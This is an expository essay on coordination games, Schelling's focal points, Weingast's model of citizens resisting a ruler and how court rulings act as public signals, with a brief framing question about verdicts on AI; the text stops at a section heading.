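# Court rulings as focal points for public resistance to rulers, and whether verdicts on AI could work the same way

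## Why people who oppose a ruler may still not resist: ideas to 1992

Courts command no soldiers, yet governments often obey rulings that go against them. One explanation, from game theory (the mathematical study of choices in which each person's best act depends on what others do), is that rulings are public. When a court announces that the government has broken a limit, citizens learn of the breach and know that everyone else has heard of it too. Each can then expect others to join in resisting, and a government that foresees this has reason to obey. The political scientist Barry Weingast published the best-known model of such citizens in 1997, and later writers added courts to it. The same reasoning bears on whether people who oversee artificial intelligence could rally those able to stop a developer or a system by publicly finding that it has crossed a limit. The underlying ideas are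 older than Weingast's model, and most were developed without courts in mind.

### Obedience without support

Imagine a ruler whom nearly everyone in a country would like to restrain. (A ruler here is whoever holds the power to be limited, whether a monarch, a president or a governing party.) The police can arrest a few hundred protesters but could do nothing against a hundred thousand. Almost any citizen would join the large crowd, but none wants to be in the small one. If they all expect the others to stay at home, they all stay at home, and the ruler goes on as before. Staying at home is sensible, not cowardly, for anyone who expects to protest alone. In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Chwe (2001) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that if people each believe the rest will obey a self-proclaimed superior, they must all obey "by the mere supposition of the others' continued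 obedience".

Game theorists call such a pattern an equilibrium, which means that no one gains by abandoning it while everyone else keeps to it. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, the economist Roger Myerson explains an equilibrium as a prediction that each person does best to help fulfil if everyone expects it to come true. Universal obedience is an equilibrium, and so is universal resistance, because nobody in a crowd of a hundred thousand gains by going home while the others stay. A situation with several equilibria, in which each person's best act depends on what others are expected to do, is a coordination problem. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, and *Converting social conflict* (Leeson, Coyne and Boettke, 2006) traces it to his example of two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything.

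The citizens' coordination problem is known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best if they all stay and worst if he waits for the stag after the others have left, while a hare is a modest but safe return. Hunters who want the same thing may therefore act differently, depending on whether they trust the others to stay. Chwe calls this kind of game the "assurance game", which more directly describes what the hunters lack, assurance that the others will stay.

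A coordination problem differs from a free-rider problem. In a free-rider problem, each person would rather leave the work to others, whatever the others do. Every herdsman wants the common field to stay green, for example, but each overgrazes it. The remedy is to change what people want to do, through fines, shaming or the threat of future retaliation. A coordination problem can be solved by changing only what people expect of one another. They don't need to share the same aims, either. Chwe describes a protest made up of militants who will turn out with a handful of others, moderates who will come once the crowd makes it look reasonable, and hangers-on who care little for the cause but like a big crowd. This is still a coordination problem as long as a larger turnout never makes anyone less willing to join.

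It is debatable whether resistance to a ruler is a coordination problem. An old line of work on collective action treats protest as a free-rider problem, because one more marcher rarely decides the outcome and people who stay home also benefit from any freedom won. Chwe sides with scholars who think coordination describes political protest better, and adds that even punishing free riders requires people to coordinate. The distinction matters because a signal can help people who want to act together but makes little difference to people who would stay home anyway.

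### How people settle on one equilibrium

Citizens who want to act together may be unable to confer. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used puzzles to study the general form of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In the most famous puzzle, you have to meet somebody in New York City, but you haven't agreed on a place and can't communicate. The other person has the same instructions. You would be very unlikely to meet by chance. Yet more than half of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when he also asked them to guess the hour, nearly all of them picked noon. His sample was small and, in his word, unscientific. It came from New Haven, Connecticut, which he thought might explain why people chose a railway station.

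Schelling used the term "focal point" for the equilibrium that people expect one another to choose because something makes it stand out. Grand Central is no better a meeting place than many others, but people choose it because each expects the other to think of it and to expect the same in return. What stands out depends on who the people are and what they have in common, and it has to be unique. In one of Schelling's map puzzles, which showed a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who preferred crossroads chose four different ones. A public with many grievances against its ruler and no reason to single one out is in a similar position to those four. Extra information can also make coordination harder. When two people had to divide a tax bill without conferring and knew only each other's incomes, most divided it in proportion to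 income. When Schelling added family size, spending habits and other details, most chose an even split, the one answer that still stood out.

Focal points work even when people's interests conflict. In another puzzle, one man has lost some money and another has found it. Each must write down a claim, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than the total. A respected mediator suggests to each man separately that the owner take roughly two-thirds. All fifteen people who tried the puzzle wrote down the mediator's figure, including the seven finders, who would have done better with an even split. The mediator had no power over them, but his suggestion made one answer more conspicuous than the rest.

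Schelling also gives the example of a traffic jam at an intersection, which legal scholars later used as a model for how law itself might work. A bystander steps in and starts directing cars. He has no badge and cannot fine anyone, so his signals have, in Schelling's phrase, "only the power of suggestion". Drivers still obey him, even those he holds back, because they too gain when the jam clears and no one else is offering directions. If the bystander is compared to a court, the drivers correspond to the citizens, who need to act together. The ruler is more like an obstacle in the road, because he does not want to be restrained, whereas every driver wants the jam to end.

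Schelling discussed how riotous mobs coordinate. A leader can help a crowd act in unison, but the authorities can find and remove him. The crowd then needs another signal to assure each member that he won't act alone, and Schelling thought "incidents" served this purpose. An arrest or a shooting may bring out people who were just as angry the week before, because each now has a reason to expect the others to come.

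A focal point can select among equilibria but cannot create one, as Myerson illustrates with a crown. A group of strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each must write down one name. If all the names match, everyone wins a prize and the person named wins a larger one. Just before they write, somebody walks in and sets a large shiny crown on one player's head. The players may well all write that player's name, although the crown has no effect on the prizes. But if each player is instead rewarded only for the number of times his own name is written, everyone writes his own name, however large the crown. Similarly, if each citizen would prefer to stay at home even when a hundred thousand others march, no announcement will get them to march.

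### What everyone knows, and what everyone knows that everyone knows

To coordinate people, a signal must also be common knowledge: each person knows of it, knows that the others know of it, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. In Chwe's example, you and I are co-workers separated by the crowd on a packed bus when a mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts to us to get off and have a drink. Each of us would like to, but only if the other comes. If I hear the shout but can't tell whether you did, I stay on. If I see you look up but doubt that you saw me, I still stay on, because you may be staying on if you don't know that I heard. We both get off only when our eyes meet, which makes the shout common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis set out the idea in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in the 1970s. Chwe applied it to ceremonies,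 advertising and protest.

The same reasoning explains why a thousand private letters can do less than one public announcement. Suppose a clerk discovers a transgression by the ruler, meaning an act that breaks a limit and harms people, and sends sealed letters about it to a thousand citizens. Each recipient stays at home because they don't know whether anyone else received a letter. Suppose each then learns, again privately, about the other 999 letters. Each now knows that the others know about the transgression, but may suspect that the others still think they were the only recipients and will stay at home for that reason. Every further private message removes one doubt but leaves another. If the clerk instead reads the letter aloud in the main square, all the doubts disappear at once, because everyone there can see everyone else listening.

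Chwe found a close match in the American presidential campaign of 1996, when a firm working for Bob Dole made more than ten thousand telephone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. Dole's spokesman defended the calls by saying that they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. The one difference was that a person watching a commercial knows that others are watching it, while a person answering the telephone does not know that others are getting the same call. Chwe adds that this difference would remain even if fewer people had seen the commercial than had received a call. Moving a list of names from the "cc" line of an email to the "bcc" line has the same effect.

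Governments seem to understand this well. The price of bread in Egypt stayed the same for nearly thirty years, and when President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, there were major riots. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller or quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer could notice the change without knowing how many others had noticed it. Chwe gives the same explanation for why censors target mass meetings, flags and even graffiti. People can be very wrong about what others think. In a 1972 survey, 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 percent believed that most white people in their area did.

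Chwe acknowledges a possible objection, that nobody reasons through "I know that she knows that I know" to any depth. The bus story suggests a partial reply, since two people who catch each other's eye grasp the whole series at once without working through it. Publicity can also help rulers, who hold processions and coronations for the same reason that rebels hold rallies. On Chwe's account, a ceremony helps to keep a king in place by showing every onlooker how many others have turned out to honour him.

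### A constitution as a convention

By the late 1980s, researchers had begun using these tools to study constitutions, where they faced an old problem. Many theorists thought of a constitution as a contract, among the citizens or between them and their rulers, but a contract needs someone to enforce it. Klochko and Ordeshook, in *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design*, show how attempts to name an enforcer become circular. If some powerful group outside the constitution enforces it, then either the country is not a democracy or we must explain what restrains that group. If the courts enforce it, we must explain what keeps the courts within their own powers. The usual answer is the legislature or the executive, which the constitution was supposed to restrain in the first place.

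Russell Hardin proposed a way out in "Why a Constitution?", a 1989 chapter. Farber (1990), in *The Federalist Papers and the New Institutionalism*, reviewed the volume in which it appeared and set out the argument. A commercial contract guards against a party who takes the benefit and then cheats. The American constitution specified no such exchange, had no outside authority to enforce it, and gave nobody a general reason to sign up in the hope of cheating later. Hardin thought it was more like the convention of driving on the right, which people follow because others do. Once such a convention is in place, almost everyone is better off with it than with no rule, and it is difficult to move a whole population to a different one. On this view, a constitution needs no outside enforcer and not much prior consent, which helps explain why the American constitution, ratified by narrow margins,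 soon commanded the support even of people who had fought it. Hardin held this position for the rest of his career. *Social Yes; Contract No* (Hardin, 2014) repeats that establishing a constitution is "a massive act of coordination" and adds that people who defy a settled convention often end up worse off without anyone having to punish them.

The line between contract and convention is less sharp than Hardin drew it. Donald Wittman, who co-edited the volume, pointed out that many long-term contracts have the traits Hardin reserved for conventions, and Farber agreed but still found the idea promising. Galligan and Versteeg (2013), in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, still treat contract as one of four ways to understand a constitution, along with coordination, shared values and the interests of the powerful. For resistance, though, the label matters less than Hardin's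 claim that enforcement depends on what citizens expect of one another.

Peter Ordeshook (1992), in *Constitutional Stability*, built on Hardin and asked what makes such an arrangement last. According to Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, he argued that people can also coordinate by ethnicity, language or race, so a constitution endures only if the expectations it creates are stronger than the ones based on those ties. Its rules must be clear enough for politicians to plan around, and it should leave current policy disputes to ordinary politics. Citizens who lose under the rules then have a reason to accept the loss, because they cannot foresee which procedure will favour them next time and because breaking the rules once may lead to chaos. Ordeshook even argued that the American Civil War counts as a success of the constitution.

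In their later paper, Klochko and Ordeshook conclude from this that constitutions should be short and simple, because complex rules cannot coordinate anyone. They compare the custom of giving up a bus seat to an old woman with a parody of it in legal language, with ages, distances and a medical certificate. The custom works because everybody can understand it. They grant that it leaves some cases in doubt, which they would have common sense, the courts and a slowly changing consensus settle.

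Everyone on the road can see that a car is on the wrong side, but people may honestly disagree about whether a president who rules by emergency decree has broken the constitution or used a power that it grants. Calvert and Johnson objected that both Hardin and Ordeshook wrote as though a country coordinates once, at the founding, and can then rely on the result. In practice, a written text rarely settles how it applies to a new case. The Hungarian constitution declared the country a state under the rule of law, but somebody had to say what that phrase required. The Constitutional Court developed a principle of "legal certainty" from it and relied on that principle in its welfare decisions of 1995. If each citizen decides privately whether the ruler has broken a limit, none can be sure what the others think, and if the ruler decides, the limit restrains nobody. Hardin and Ordeshook had explained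 why people might defend a limit that they all recognised, but not who would tell everyone publicly that the ruler had broken it.

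## Weingast's 1997 model of citizens who police the state

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast treated the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose differences are hard to settle without help. Central to his model is divide-and-rule, in which a ruler takes from one group of citizens and shares the proceeds with another, which then has a reason not to resist. Hardin's comparison of a constitution to the convention of driving on one side of the road does not capture this tactic, because a ruler can often buy off some citizens but a reckless driver cannot buy off half the other drivers.

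The game has three players: a ruler, whom Weingast called the sovereign, and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can transgress against both groups, one of them, or neither. Both groups see what he has done, and each then decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to challenge him or acquiesce. The transgression fails only if both challenge. A group that challenges alone ends up worse off than if it had acquiesced, and the ruler keeps what he took.

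The numbers below come from an open-access version of the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), not from Weingast's own paper. If the ruler leaves everyone alone, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. A transgression takes 6 from its victim but gives the ruler only 3, because half is wasted. When he harms just one group, he gives 1 of those 3 to the other as a bribe. A group loses 1 by challenging him, whether or not the challenge works. A joint challenge leaves the ruler with 0 and each group with 7. The table lists the payoffs in the order ruler, A, B.

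| Ruler's act | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms neither group | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harms both groups | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harms A and bribes B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

The case in which he harms B and bribes A is the mirror image of the last row.

### A single round

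Suppose the ruler harms both groups. If A acquiesces, it gets 2 whatever B does. If A challenges, it gets 7 when B joins in and 1 when B stays out. Let p be the probability A assigns to B challenging. A's expected payoff from challenging is then 7p + (1 − p), or 1 + 6p. This is more than 2 when p is above 1/6, so A should challenge in that case. B faces the same choice. This is the stag hunt again, with one equilibrium in which both groups challenge and another in which neither does.

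The threshold of 1/6 is the cost of challenging divided by the loss that a successful challenge would reverse. If the ruler raised the cost from 1 to 3 by jailing protesters, each group would challenge only if it saw at least an even chance that the other would join. If the cost stayed at 1 but there were ten groups, all of which had to challenge and each of which decided independently, A would have to think each of the other nine about 82 percent likely to do so. A public signal can help by changing these estimates. With two groups and the original payoffs, A will acquiesce if it gives B a one-in-ten chance of resisting, but will challenge if a broadcast raises that chance to one in five.

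The calculation is different when the ruler harms only A and bribes B. B gets 9 by acquiescing. If it challenges, it gets 7 when A also challenges and 8 when A does not, so it does better to acquiesce whatever A does. A can work this out, so it expects that it would be challenging alone. It acquiesces too, because that gives it 2 rather than 1. The ruler gets 8, compared with the 6 he would have got by showing restraint.

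An announcement alone cannot get a selfish B to resist. Even if B is certain that the ruler has broken the law and that A is about to rise against him, B still gets 9 by staying out and 7 by joining. B could promise to help, but as Cason and Mui point out, A would have no reason to believe it. Joint resistance is not an equilibrium, so the announcement is as useless here as the crown was in the second version of Myerson's game.

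A ruler who plays only once will therefore never show restraint. If he expects both groups to put up with anything, he harms both and gets 12. If he expects them to unite against a general attack, he harms one and bribes the other. Leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random, the game has three, in which the ruler harms both groups, only A, or only B. Restraint would give the largest total payoff, 22, compared with 19 when he harms one group and 16 when he harms both.

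Some people will give up money to see a bully lose, so Cason and Mui also analyse a bribed group that dislikes the ruler's gains. In a simplified version of their formula, if B values the ruler's defeat at 3, joining a successful challenge is worth 10 to B, while acquiescing is worth 9. B should then challenge if it thinks A is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Joint resistance is again an equilibrium, and a signal can help bring it about, but B needs much more assurance that A will challenge than it would if the ruler had harmed B too.

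### Many rounds

Weingast's own answer to divide-and-rule relied on repetition. Rulers and citizens deal with each other year after year, and a group that takes a bribe today may be the victim tomorrow. How much this matters to a group depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. A group with a discount factor of 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next round as much as 9 now.

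Suppose each group challenges every transgression, including those that harm only the other group, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever acquiesces, both acquiesce from then on, and the ruler harms both in every later round. This threat is credible because no player would then gain by changing strategy alone. The ruler already gets 12, and a group that challenged alone would get 1 instead of 2.

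Now the ruler harms A and offers B the bribe. If B takes it, B gets 9 today and 2 in every later round. If B joins A's challenge, the ruler backs down, and B gets 7 today and 8 in every later round. B gets 2 less today by resisting, because it loses the bribe of 1 and bears the cost of challenging, also 1, but it gains 6 in every later round. With a discount factor of d, those future gains are worth 6d + 6d² + 6d³ + … = 6d/(1 − d). This is more than the 2 B gives up today when d is greater than (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 6), or 1/4.

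Resisting a larger bribe takes more patience. If the ruler gives B 2 of the 3 units that he takes from A, the threshold rises to 1/3. It can't go above 2/5, because a ruler who hands over all 3 gains nothing. So in this example, even fairly impatient groups can resist any bribe that the ruler could profitably offer.

A ruler who expects a joint challenge would get 0 from transgressing and 6 from leaving both groups alone, so he leaves them alone. This limit on his power is self-enforcing, meaning that he keeps to it because the resistance he would provoke by breaking it would leave him worse off. Weingast concluded that democracy is stable only when officials have an interest in respecting the limits on their power. In this equilibrium the ruler doesn't transgress, so nobody has to resist. The quiet depends on the resistance he would face if he did transgress, though an observer might attribute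 it to apathy or to the ruler's good character.

### Agreeing on what counts as a transgression

This arrangement works only if A and B recognise the same acts as transgressions. Suppose the ruler imposes a special levy on merchants to pay for coastal defence. The merchants call it confiscation, but the farmers think people who use the ports should pay to guard them, so they don't help the merchants resist. The farmers haven't taken a bribe and don't believe they have let anyone down, but to the merchants they seem to have acquiesced. When the ruler quarters soldiers on the farms the following year, the merchants don't help the farmers either. Cooperation has broken down even though both groups were willing to defend each other's rights.

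Groups that differ in wealth, religion or region will often disagree in this way. Each group also prefers the line that best protects its own interests, and many different lines could work if everyone defended the same one. Weingast thought citizens could rarely settle such differences through uncoordinated decisions.

A pact or a constitution can fix the line by listing forbidden acts publicly and in advance. The list changes what each group expects the other to treat as a transgression, though it changes none of the numbers in the table. The ruler also learns which acts are likely to make both groups resist. The line needn't be either group's first choice, as long as each prefers defending it to having no common line.

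Weingast applied this reasoning to elite pacts, in which the leaders of rival camps accept common rules. His sources included Terry Lynn Karl's work on Venezuela, where the main parties agreed in 1958 to respect the result of the coming election and to share in government afterwards. In the model, each party to a pact must be willing to defend it when a breach hurts only its rivals, because that is when the ruler will offer it a bribe.

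*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* gives three conditions for a constitution to enforce itself. It must publicly set sufficiently clear limits, reflect an exchange that benefits both ruler and citizens, and advance the interests of all the politically important groups. The last condition helps prevent divide-and-rule, since an important group with no stake in the bargain has little to lose by taking the ruler's money. These conditions seem hard to meet. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years.

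### The Glorious Revolution

Weingast's main historical case was England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when James II lost the throne to his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Weingast and the economist Douglass North had argued that the settlement made the Crown's promises believable. Parliament represented people with wealth, and its larger role made it much harder for a king to break his word. Their evidence came from the capital markets, where the Stuart kings had been unable to raise funds systematically after their first few years. The paper left open why a king would keep respecting Parliament's new role, and the 1997 model offers an answer.

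In the early 1680s the Crown practised something close to divide-and-rule. Charles II attacked the Whigs, who had tried to keep his brother James from the succession, by replacing the charters of towns where they were strong. The rival Tories largely supported him. James became king in 1685 and turned the Tories against the Crown as well. According to *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, he threatened the position of the Church of England, enlarged the standing army, promoted Catholic officers and tried to pack Parliament with loyalists. By 1688 the Tories feared for the Church and the Whigs for Parliament, and they agreed to unite against him.

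In the game, this is a move from harming A alone to harming both. While the Crown favoured the Tories, the Tories had little reason in the short run to help the Whigs. Once James threatened them too, they needed only enough confidence that the Whigs would act with them. The two parties could act together despite having different grievances. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed James's offences and declared such acts illegal, which gave both parties a common standard for judging later kings.

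Historians and economists dispute much of this. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) describes critics who found that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox defends the Revolution's importance but credits a different set of reforms. These criticisms apply mostly to the 1989 article, since a limit can be self-enforcing without lowering interest rates. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama, 2026) supports a view closer to the 1997 version. Using data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament, Koyama argues that the settlement did less to secure property rights than to create a solid coalition of elites, with fairly settled views on the three issues behind the Civil War and the later crises.

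But a shared view among elites doesn't show that a document produced it. Narizny (2019), in *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government*, rejects the idea that clever design solved a coordination problem in 1688. Narizny attributes the Revolution to the rise of commercial agriculture, which created landowners whose income did not depend on royal favour and who wanted equal rights under the law. On this account, the Revolution was neither innovative nor a compromise. Narizny tests this explanation by looking at who sided with the Crown and who with Parliament at the start of the Civil War, more than forty years before the Declaration.

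The model can account for part of this objection, because a landowner who doesn't need royal favours is harder to bribe. If the bribe were worth nothing to B, the discount factor would have to exceed only 1/7 instead of 1/4. B would still lose something by challenging, though, and would still need to know that A would join in. Narizny's evidence therefore reduces the credit due to the Declaration but doesn't show that coordination was unnecessary. Another complication is that William arrived with a large Dutch army, so the English parties, though united, never had to find out whether they could have removed James by themselves.

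### The balance between North and South

In *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) examine how the United States kept its own limits on government in place. They begin with the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, under which Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay. James Madison saw expectations as part of the problem, writing that "a distrust of the voluntary compliance of each other" might keep every state from complying even if all were inclined to. The states also had a free-rider problem, because each benefited from the common defence whoever paid for it. The framers created a national government that could tax citizens directly, rather than looking for a better signal to coordinate the states, so what one state expected of another mattered much less.

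In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) describe two dilemmas that every federation faces: how to keep a strong central government from overwhelming its members, and how to keep the members from shirking. In the United States, the first dilemma became the question of whether North or South would dominate the government.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that the most important protection for slavery was the balance rule, under which the country kept equal numbers of free and slave states. This gave each section half the Senate, so either could block national laws. When Missouri sought to join as a slave state in 1819, no free territory was ready to match it. Northerners in the House of Representatives voted to admit Missouri only if it gradually freed its slaves, and Southerners in the Senate blocked this. The Compromise of 1820 paired Missouri with Maine, divided the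 remaining territories into free and slave areas, and made the balance rule explicit for future admissions. Over the next three decades, Congress kept the balance by matching new slave states with new free ones.

The compromise resembles a pact in Weingast's sense because it drew a public line that both sides could recognise. But the line held mainly because each section had a veto, not because Northerners and Southerners stood ready to defend each other. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* explains that attacks on slavery could not get past the veto, so most Northerners saw little point in them. The balance between free and slave states also had to be constantly maintained. California joined as a free state in 1850 without a slave state to match it, efforts to restore the balance by making Kansas a slave state failed, and in 1861 the two sides could not agree on another compromise.

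These cases led Weingast to put more weight on how much people stand to lose. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises what he and Sonia Mittal call the limit condition: citizens who feel that a government threatens their wealth or safety will often support action outside the constitution to stop it. So a constitution is more likely to last if it keeps the stakes of politics low. Mittal and Weingast's *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) concludes that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery.

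That exception covered almost four million enslaved people by 1860, and the agreements between the sections depended on keeping them enslaved. In the game, enslaved people would be a third group whose resistance neither A nor B expected to need or feared enough to prevent. A self-enforcing limit protects the groups whose joint resistance a ruler has to worry about, and it can be quite stable while those groups cooperate at the expense of everyone else.

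### What the model leaves open

When the discount factor is above 1/4, restraint can last but isn't guaranteed to. The same repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler harms A and bribes B in every round. Both groups acquiesce unless he attacks them both, which he never does. A would resist with B's help but has no reason to expect it. Greater patience doesn't rule out this equilibrium. The model therefore explains how a country could have either limited government or permanent divide-and-rule, but which one it gets depends on factors outside the model.

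This also makes the argument hard to test against history. Whether a limit held or failed, we can explain the outcome afterward by saying that the groups did or did not coordinate. A better test would need evidence of what each group expected of the other before the ruler acted, which is hard to recover from the 1680s. Cason and Mui add that the ruler can also respond to past behavior, by making a bribed group his next victim if it resists.

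The threat that supports restraint is also severe, because one lapse by either group ends cooperation for good. Even an honest misunderstanding, like the one over the merchants' levy, would end it. Real groups would probably try to make peace and start again, but if B expects A to forgive it next year, B has more reason to take this year's bribe. A milder punishment can still work if it lasts long enough, but the groups would have to agree on when it ends.

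Perhaps the most doubtful simplification is that each group acts as one person. "A challenges at a cost of 1" may stand for ten thousand people, each deciding whether to risk arrest. Each has to guess what the others in A will do before worrying about B, and may be tempted to let the rest take the risk. The assumption is more reasonable for Whig and Tory leaders, who knew one another and could meet, than for a scattered public. This may be why Weingast's best examples are bargains among elites.

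None of the model's three players is a court. Both groups of citizens see what the ruler has done, and a pact helps them classify the acts its drafters foresaw, but other acts are harder to classify. The forum post *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created* objects that the Declaration of Rights was vague. The Declaration said, for example, that Parliaments "ought to be held frequently", without saying how often. If William had let two years pass without one, Whigs and Tories would each have had to decide for themselves whether he had broken his side of the bargain.

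## How courts entered the theory, 2000 to 2014

A court could have told Whigs and Tories whether two years without a Parliament broke the Declaration of Rights, but it could not have forced William to call one. Its ruling would have mattered only if it changed what the two parties expected of each other. From about 2000, scholars began to explain how a ruling might do that, and why people might go along even with one they thought was wrong.

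### Law without sanctions

Economists of law usually assume that it works through punishment. A fine makes speeding more expensive, so people speed less. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argued that a law can also change behaviour without punishment, by making one equilibrium stand out. Suppose a country has no custom about which side of the road to drive on, and the government announces that drivers should keep left. Everybody knows that it never enforces such announcements. Two drivers who meet lose nothing if both keep left or both keep right, and lose 20 each otherwise. A driver therefore does better on the left if she thinks an oncoming driver is more than 50 percent likely to keep left too. She had no reason to favour either side before the announcement, but it gives her a slight reason to expect others on the left, and she knows that they have the same reason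 to expect her there.

The drivers don't have to respect the government for this to work, because even someone who despises it wants to avoid a head-on collision. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, a report of a later talk by McAdams, gives the example of a one-way sign, which could work even if nobody feared a fine or thought the sign had any authority.

In 2000 the evidence for this came from experiments that did not involve law. McAdams cites one in which pairs of players had to match each other's choice among three equally good options. They succeeded 40 percent of the time when left alone and 98 percent when the experimenters suggested an option. In another, groups of four matched about 18 percent of the time without a suggestion and 79 percent when one randomly chosen player could send the others one.

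Even if a stranger's suggestion works this well, McAdams argued, courts and legislatures have an advantage because their announcements tend to be better publicised and more distinctive than others. Suppose many people are already campaigning for each of three systems of measurement. One more private endorsement would go unnoticed, but a government has only one official system, so its choice stands out. Officials may also gain a reputation, because when people do what a judge announced, the judge seems to have predicted their behaviour, though the announcement helped to cause it. People then pay more attention to the judge's next announcement.

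Most legal disputes involve more conflict than choosing which side of the road to drive on. McAdams modelled them with a game called Hawk-Dove, in which two people claim the same thing and each can either insist or give way. If both insist, they fight and lose 2 each. If only one insists, that person gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, they share it and get 1 each. If p is the probability that the other side will insist, insisting is worth 2 − 4p on average and giving way is worth 1 − p, so a person does better by giving way when p is above 1/3. When a judge finds for A, B thinks A is more likely to insist, and A thinks B is less likely to. If B's estimate rises above 1/3 and A's falls below it, A insists and B gives way, so the ruling settles the dispute without having to be enforced. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, later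 looked for this effect in the laboratory.

The best historical example in McAdams's article is medieval Iceland, which for several hundred years had courts but no police or sheriffs. A man who won his case had to gather his relatives and enforce the judgment himself. The ruling still helped him, because it made his allies easier to rally and gave his opponent's allies an excuse to stay out. It mainly affected people outside the case, and a court that rules against a government also depends on such people.

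People don't follow every suggestion. McAdams notes that drivers will ignore a white line painted so far to one side that a car can't fit in one of the lanes. In one experiment, players could split ten points evenly or in one of two lopsided ways. When the experimenters kept recommending the same lopsided split, more than half of the players ignored them and stuck with the even one. When the experimenters alternated between the two lopsided splits, so that each player sometimes got the larger share, everyone eventually followed. People seem more willing to accept an unfavourable ruling when they expect other rulings to favour them.

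A dispute with a ruler is also less equal than one between two Icelandic farmers, who each have something to fear from a fight. A ruler with an army has little to fear from one citizen who insists on her rights, so a ruling can change his behaviour only if it makes him expect many people to act at once.

### An alarm and a signal

In 2009 the legal scholar David Law proposed a theory of how courts bring this about. He argued that judicial review, the power of a court to strike down acts of government that violate the constitution, is democratic, although many constitutional scholars have called it undemocratic because it lets judges overrule elected politicians. In a democracy the government is supposed to work for the people on the terms set out in the constitution, much as a manager works for the owners of a firm. Like a manager, a government may take more power than it was granted, or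 use its power against those it works for. To stop this, the people must find out about it and be able to act together, and a court can help with both.

Few citizens have time to read emergency decrees and compare them with the constitution. A court informs them by making the comparison and publishing a fairly reliable answer that is easy to learn. A court also coordinates people, because its rulings are public enough to become common knowledge, and Law thought this could explain why governments obey them. The people who could act together to punish a government for defying a ruling can be called that ruling's audience.

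A court ruling can inform people and help them coordinate, but sometimes they need only one of these. Suppose a minister secretly moves money from the state pension fund to the ruling party a month before a two-party election. Voters who would throw the ruling party out for this only need to find out about it, because they vote in secret and none of them risks arrest by being the only one to vote that way. Telling each voter privately would work as well as announcing a ruling in public.

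Suppose a president cancels an election on live television. Everyone knows what he has done, so they don't need a court to inform them. But a worker willing to join a general strike may not know whether her colleagues see the cancellation as a coup or a sensible delay, or when they would strike. If a court declares the cancellation void and orders a vote by 1 June, she has a better idea of what they will think and when they will act. If the government instead secretly tapped the telephones of opposition politicians, people would need to learn about it before they could coordinate. A newspaper may inform people as well as a court does, but it is less likely to coordinate them if a rival paper defends the government the same morning.

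Law also argued that an unpopular ruling can make a court stronger if people widely comply with it, because they then expect compliance next time. This contrasts with the common assumption that a court has a stock of public goodwill and uses some of it up with each unpopular decision.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could work. Suppose people think it equally likely that their court's rulings have influence of their own or that they succeed only when they are popular. Either way, nine out of ten popular rulings are obeyed, so people learn nothing when the government obeys one. Unpopular rulings are obeyed nine times out of ten if the court has influence of its own, but only three times out of ten if it doesn't. Seeing the government obey an unpopular ruling therefore raises the probability that the court has such influence from 50 to 75 percent, and a second such case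 raises it to 90 percent. If the government then defies one unpopular ruling, the probability falls to 56 percent, so a new court might reasonably avoid a confrontation it expects to lose.

The same mechanism helps rulers who control a court. If citizens expect the court to condemn serious transgressions and it approves one, each citizen has less reason to expect the others to resist. A ruler may therefore be better off with a compliant court than with none. Citizens also have to hear about a court's condemnation for it to prompt resistance, a condition that the political scientist Georg Vanberg had already studied in Germany.

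It is harder to explain why people would defend a ruling they dislike. Law argued that they value having a court that monitors the ruler, and will protect its independence even when they think it has ruled against the wrong person. This treats the people as having a single interest. In Weingast's game they are at least two groups, and the ruler has bribed one of them. A member of that group may understand the ruling perfectly, expect the other group to rise up, and still prefer to keep the bribe. Whether she values the court enough to give up the bribe depends on how often it acts on her behalf.

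### Two buyers and a seller

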